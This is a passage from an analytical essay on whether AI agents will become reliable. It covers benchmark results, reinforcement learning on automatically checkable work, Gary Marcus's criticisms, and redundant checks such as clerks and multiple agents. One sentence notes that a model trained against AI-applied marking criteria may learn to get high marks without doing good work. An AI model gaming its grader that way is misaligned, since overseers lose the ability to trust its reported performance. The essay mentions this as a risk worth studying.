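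The comparison is a good warning, but the argument requires only a limited number of doublings. Going from 50% to 99% reliability takes 6 doublings of the time horizon on the half-life model and 11 on the logistic curve. Measured horizons have doubled almost nine times since GPT-4 in March 2023, from four minutes to 27 hours.

Whether they can double that many times again depends partly on computing power. Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap* estimates that the effective computing power available for AI, which includes gains from more efficient methods, has grown about tenfold a year since 2022. Steady gains in benchmark scores have required roughly exponential growth in computing power, and the essay says investors and power grids probably can't support this pace for much longer. It adds that nobody can predict future reliability with much confidence.

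### When the task changes

The conclusion also doesn't quite follow from the premises. An agent's success rate could rise every year but never pass 97%, because 3% of requests leave out a fact the agent cannot discover. To collect that fact, the airline would have to change its booking form.

People also delegate harder tasks as agents improve, as Codex users did. If they always delegated the longest tasks that agents could complete half the time, half their tasks would fail no matter how long those tasks became. They would get much more useful work done but would still describe agents as unreliable.

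As the agent improves, the airline may also be tempted to stop checking its work. Suppose the agent gets 1% of refunds wrong and a clerk catches nine of every ten mistakes, so one refund in 1,000 reaches a customer with an error. If the airline removes the clerk, the agent's own error rate must fall to 0.1% for customers to see no more errors than before. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring more reliability from agents that act more independently.

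None of this refutes the claim about a fixed task. Future agents may well reliably process the kinds of refunds that today's agents get wrong. The claim would be doubtful if the 50% horizon kept doubling through several generations of models while the failure rate on a fixed set of short, ordinary, well-specified tasks stayed the same.

### Why checkable work improves fastest

The delay may be much shorter in some fields than in others because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program marks each one, and the developers adjust the model to make answers like the ones that passed more likely. This works very well when a program can mark thousands of answers quickly and correctly, as it can for a proof in Lean or code with good tests. It works badly for questions of judgment, which no program can mark. In mathematics, users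 can also run the same check after training to discard wrong answers.

Arachne argues that most benchmarks overstate progress on ordinary office work, because tasks with automatic checks are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks. The essay collects some newer benchmarks that measure other things. SusVibes, for example, asks agents to write code for real software projects and measures whether the code is secure as well as whether it works, since code can pass every functional test and still be open to attack. The best system produced working code 72.6% of the time but secure code only 29% of the time.

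Human-in-Loop-Bench tests whether an agent asks a simulated user for help when necessary information has been removed from a task or a contradiction has been added. When the benchmark first appeared, models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts if they had all the information, but only 4% to 24% if they had to notice the problem and ask. The best score has since risen to about 29%. Most training problems come with everything needed to solve them, which may be why models rarely learn to ask.

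This explanation fits the evidence well, but checkable fields have other advantages, such as a large supply of worked examples. Developers can also make more work checkable by paying experts to write marking criteria and having another AI model apply them, though the trained model may then learn to get high marks without doing good work.

Even with a perfect check, reliability becomes harder to train as failures become rarer. In a common version of reinforcement learning, developers compare each answer with the others in its batch, so the model learns nothing from a batch in which every answer passes. With eight answers per batch, a model that succeeds 90% of the time produces at least one failure in 57% of batches. At a 99.9% success rate, that falls to 0.8%. Developers would need to find harder problems or run about 70 times as many batches to get the same number of useful ones.

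If models began improving just as quickly at work that nobody can check automatically, such as choosing research questions, this explanation would be much less convincing.

### Reliability as a separate property

Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers should measure reliability separately and design for it, because capability alone will not produce it. They also discuss the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. A model that is always right is perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always claims to be certain, so measuring its reliability separately would add no information.

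They accept that this is true of a perfect model but consider it irrelevant in practice. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. In the meantime, two models with the same accuracy can differ in reliability as much as the steady and erratic agents described earlier.

Capability guarantees substantial outcome consistency well before a model is perfect, but at moderate accuracy it guarantees very little. Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's chance of success on a task. An average of squares can't be smaller than the square of the average, so an agent with an average success rate of a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². At 62.8%, GPT-5.5's accuracy on GAIA, this minimum is only 0.07, while the model's actual score was 0.60. The minimum rises to 0.64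 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%.

But this applies only to repeated runs of the same tasks under the same conditions. An agent with 99% accuracy in a test could still fail when the airline changes its database, or it could delete the database in the remaining 1% of cases. Its confidence could also be useless for identifying those cases.

The GAIA results give some support to the idea that robustness is separate from capability. GAIA has three levels of difficulty, and if robustness came from spare ability, agents should have coped better with changed conditions on the easy questions. Rabanser and colleagues found no systematic relationship between robustness and difficulty.

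It is less clear that reliability needs targeted work. Newer models are much better calibrated and break fewer rules than older ones, but they are hardly more consistent. The researchers suspect that AI companies trained specifically for calibration and safety, but the companies keep their training methods secret. The gains could therefore be evidence that targeted work helps, or they could have come from general progress.

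A developer could test whether reliability follows from capability by training two copies of a model to the same accuracy, with one copy also trained for consistency and robustness. If both copies turned out equally reliable, the case for working on reliability separately would be weak. Arachne proposes a less direct test, an index of reliability to set beside the Epoch Capabilities Index. The benchmarks in the Epoch index almost never report whether a model succeeds every time. If the two indexes rose together for years, measuring both would be unnecessary.

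### A limit built into present methods

Some critics doubt that current methods can produce dependable systems. Marcus has long argued that language models need to work with symbolic software, meaning programs that follow explicit rules, such as calculators and proof checkers. He suspects that some problems, including hallucinations and accurate reasoning about how the world works, "may simply not be amenable to current approaches".

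*Misplaced panic over AI progress* raises that possibility, and also credits much of the recent progress to symbolic tools that companies have connected to their models. Marcus has since softened his tone on reliability a little. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) allows that "there is an argument that things are improving", but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars companies are investing.

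Nine days later, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but explained why he expects little to follow from it. An exceptional mathematician guided the work for months. He and Claude also had Lean and its library mathlib, with more than two million lines of mathematics that people had already written in checkable form. Medicine and business have nothing like it. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which impressed everybody but did not generalise to much else.

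The point about Lean is strong and fits the training explanation. The chess comparison is weaker because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software and draft reports. OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt, also show that AI can solve many lesser problems without an expert's guidance.

Marcus's predictions have a mixed record. In July 2025, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted that AI would make rapid progress on open mathematical problems. According to Todd, Marcus called this "pure fantasy", but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of these problems. Marcus has also warned since 2023 that generative AI might be a commercial dud. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion, though they still struggle to make a profit. Marcus admits that high valuations lasted much longer than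 he expected.

Other predictions held. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) predicted that artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the full range of human mental abilities, would not arrive that year. Elon Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any human by about the end of 2025. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) notes that Musk now expects AI to be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus also says he predicted in 2024 that verification-based methods would help mathematics more than other fields, and they did.

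Two older challenges are still open. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) offered Musk a bet on whether general AI would arrive by 2029, with a list of tasks to settle it. One was to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check. After 17 million lines of Lean on the Riemann hypothesis, AI seems close to doing this, if it can't already. Another was to reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language. Carlini's agents wrote a compiler ten times that long, but it had bugs they could not fix.

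Marcus was therefore wrong about how much mathematics AI could do, but he has so far been right that dependable work elsewhere would lag behind. This lag doesn't establish a permanent limit, because the delay argument also predicts it. Hallucinations, one of his examples, have become much rarer on tests such as AA-Omniscience.

Tax work would be a fair test, because Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone work out a corporate tax return. Arachne reports that GPT-5.5 Pro succeeded on 78% of single attempts at TaxBench, which uses real clients' questions and documents, but succeeded on all five attempts only 29% of the time. If a model built with current methods prepared 99% of varied returns to an accountant's standard, that would be strong evidence against a built-in limit. Critics should say beforehand whether the model may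 use a calculator and tax software. Otherwise they could credit any success to those symbolic tools, and no result could prove them wrong.

### Checks, redundancy and institutions

Human experts are not very reliable on their own either. Surgeons make mistakes, so nurses count the instruments before anyone closes the wound. Pharmacists check doctors' prescriptions, and appeal courts correct judges. On this view, people should ask whether a hospital or an airline that uses AI is reliable as a whole, and a model can be useful long before it is reliable on its own.

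Some of these checks need no intelligence. The refund agent's mistakes cost an average of $1.50 per refund because it occasionally sent $10,000 to a stranger. If software sent every refund above $500 to a clerk, the agent's worst mistake would cost $500, and the average would fall to about 55 cents, compared with $1 for the human clerks. The agent would make just as many mistakes as before, but the airline would be better off with it than with the clerks.

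Companies already rely heavily on human checks. Arachne cites Pan and colleagues, who found that 68% of agents in commercial use took at most ten steps before a person intervened. These checks take time, which may limit how much people gain from AI. Demirer, Yang and Musolff studied 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that coding agents increased coding activity by 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. The time needed to review the extra code probably explains part of the difference.

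AI systems could save that time by checking each other. Suppose two agents each get 1% of refunds wrong, and the airline pays only when they agree on the amount. In the worst case, whenever both are wrong, they give the same wrong amount. How often the airline pays a wrong amount then depends on how many of their mistakes have a shared cause, such as a fare rule that both misread.

| Share of each agent's mistakes with a shared cause | Wrong refunds per 10,000 with one agent | With two agents |
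|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| 10% | 100 | about 11 |
| 50% | 100 | about 50 |

Adding a third agent would nearly eliminate the independent mistakes but would not reduce the shared ones. With half of the mistakes shared, the airline could add 100 agents and still issue about 50 wrong refunds.

Two runs of the same model often fail on the same tasks. On a banking version of *τ-bench*, GPT-5.5 completed about 37% of tasks on a single attempt and about 21% on all four attempts. If failures were independent between attempts, it would have completed only 2% on all four, so a second run would be a poor check on the first.

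In tax work, by contrast, failures may be independent from one attempt to the next. TaxBench's 29% is what independent failures would produce, since 0.78^5 is about 0.29. If they are independent, taking a majority vote among five attempts could raise the success rate from 78% to about 93%, at least for questions with a single right answer. But TaxBench may have calculated the 29% by raising the average to the fifth power, in which case the match would not be evidence of independence.

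Using models from different companies should help, but perhaps not by much. Marcus observes that AI companies use very similar techniques and train on very similar data. He was explaining why none of them could keep a commercial lead, but the similarity is also a reason to expect their models to make the same mistakes. The 160 problems in the reasoning experiment included some that at least three quarters of the models failed to solve.

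Human experts, such as doctors who learned from the same textbooks, share mistakes too. Institutions deal with this partly by using different kinds of checks. An opposing lawyer who looks up a citation has different information and a strong motive to find fault, and a proof checker isn't affected by how persuasive an argument sounds. AI systems probably need the same variety, so a rule in the payment software may be a more useful check than another language model.

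An airline could measure how well its checks work by planting known errors among its refunds. If an AI reviewer and a clerk each miss 10% of the errors, and their misses are independent, only 1% should get past both. If 8% get past both, the second check adds little. If many industries found similar results, even when they combined different kinds of checks, that would be strong evidence that institutions can't make up for unreliable models.
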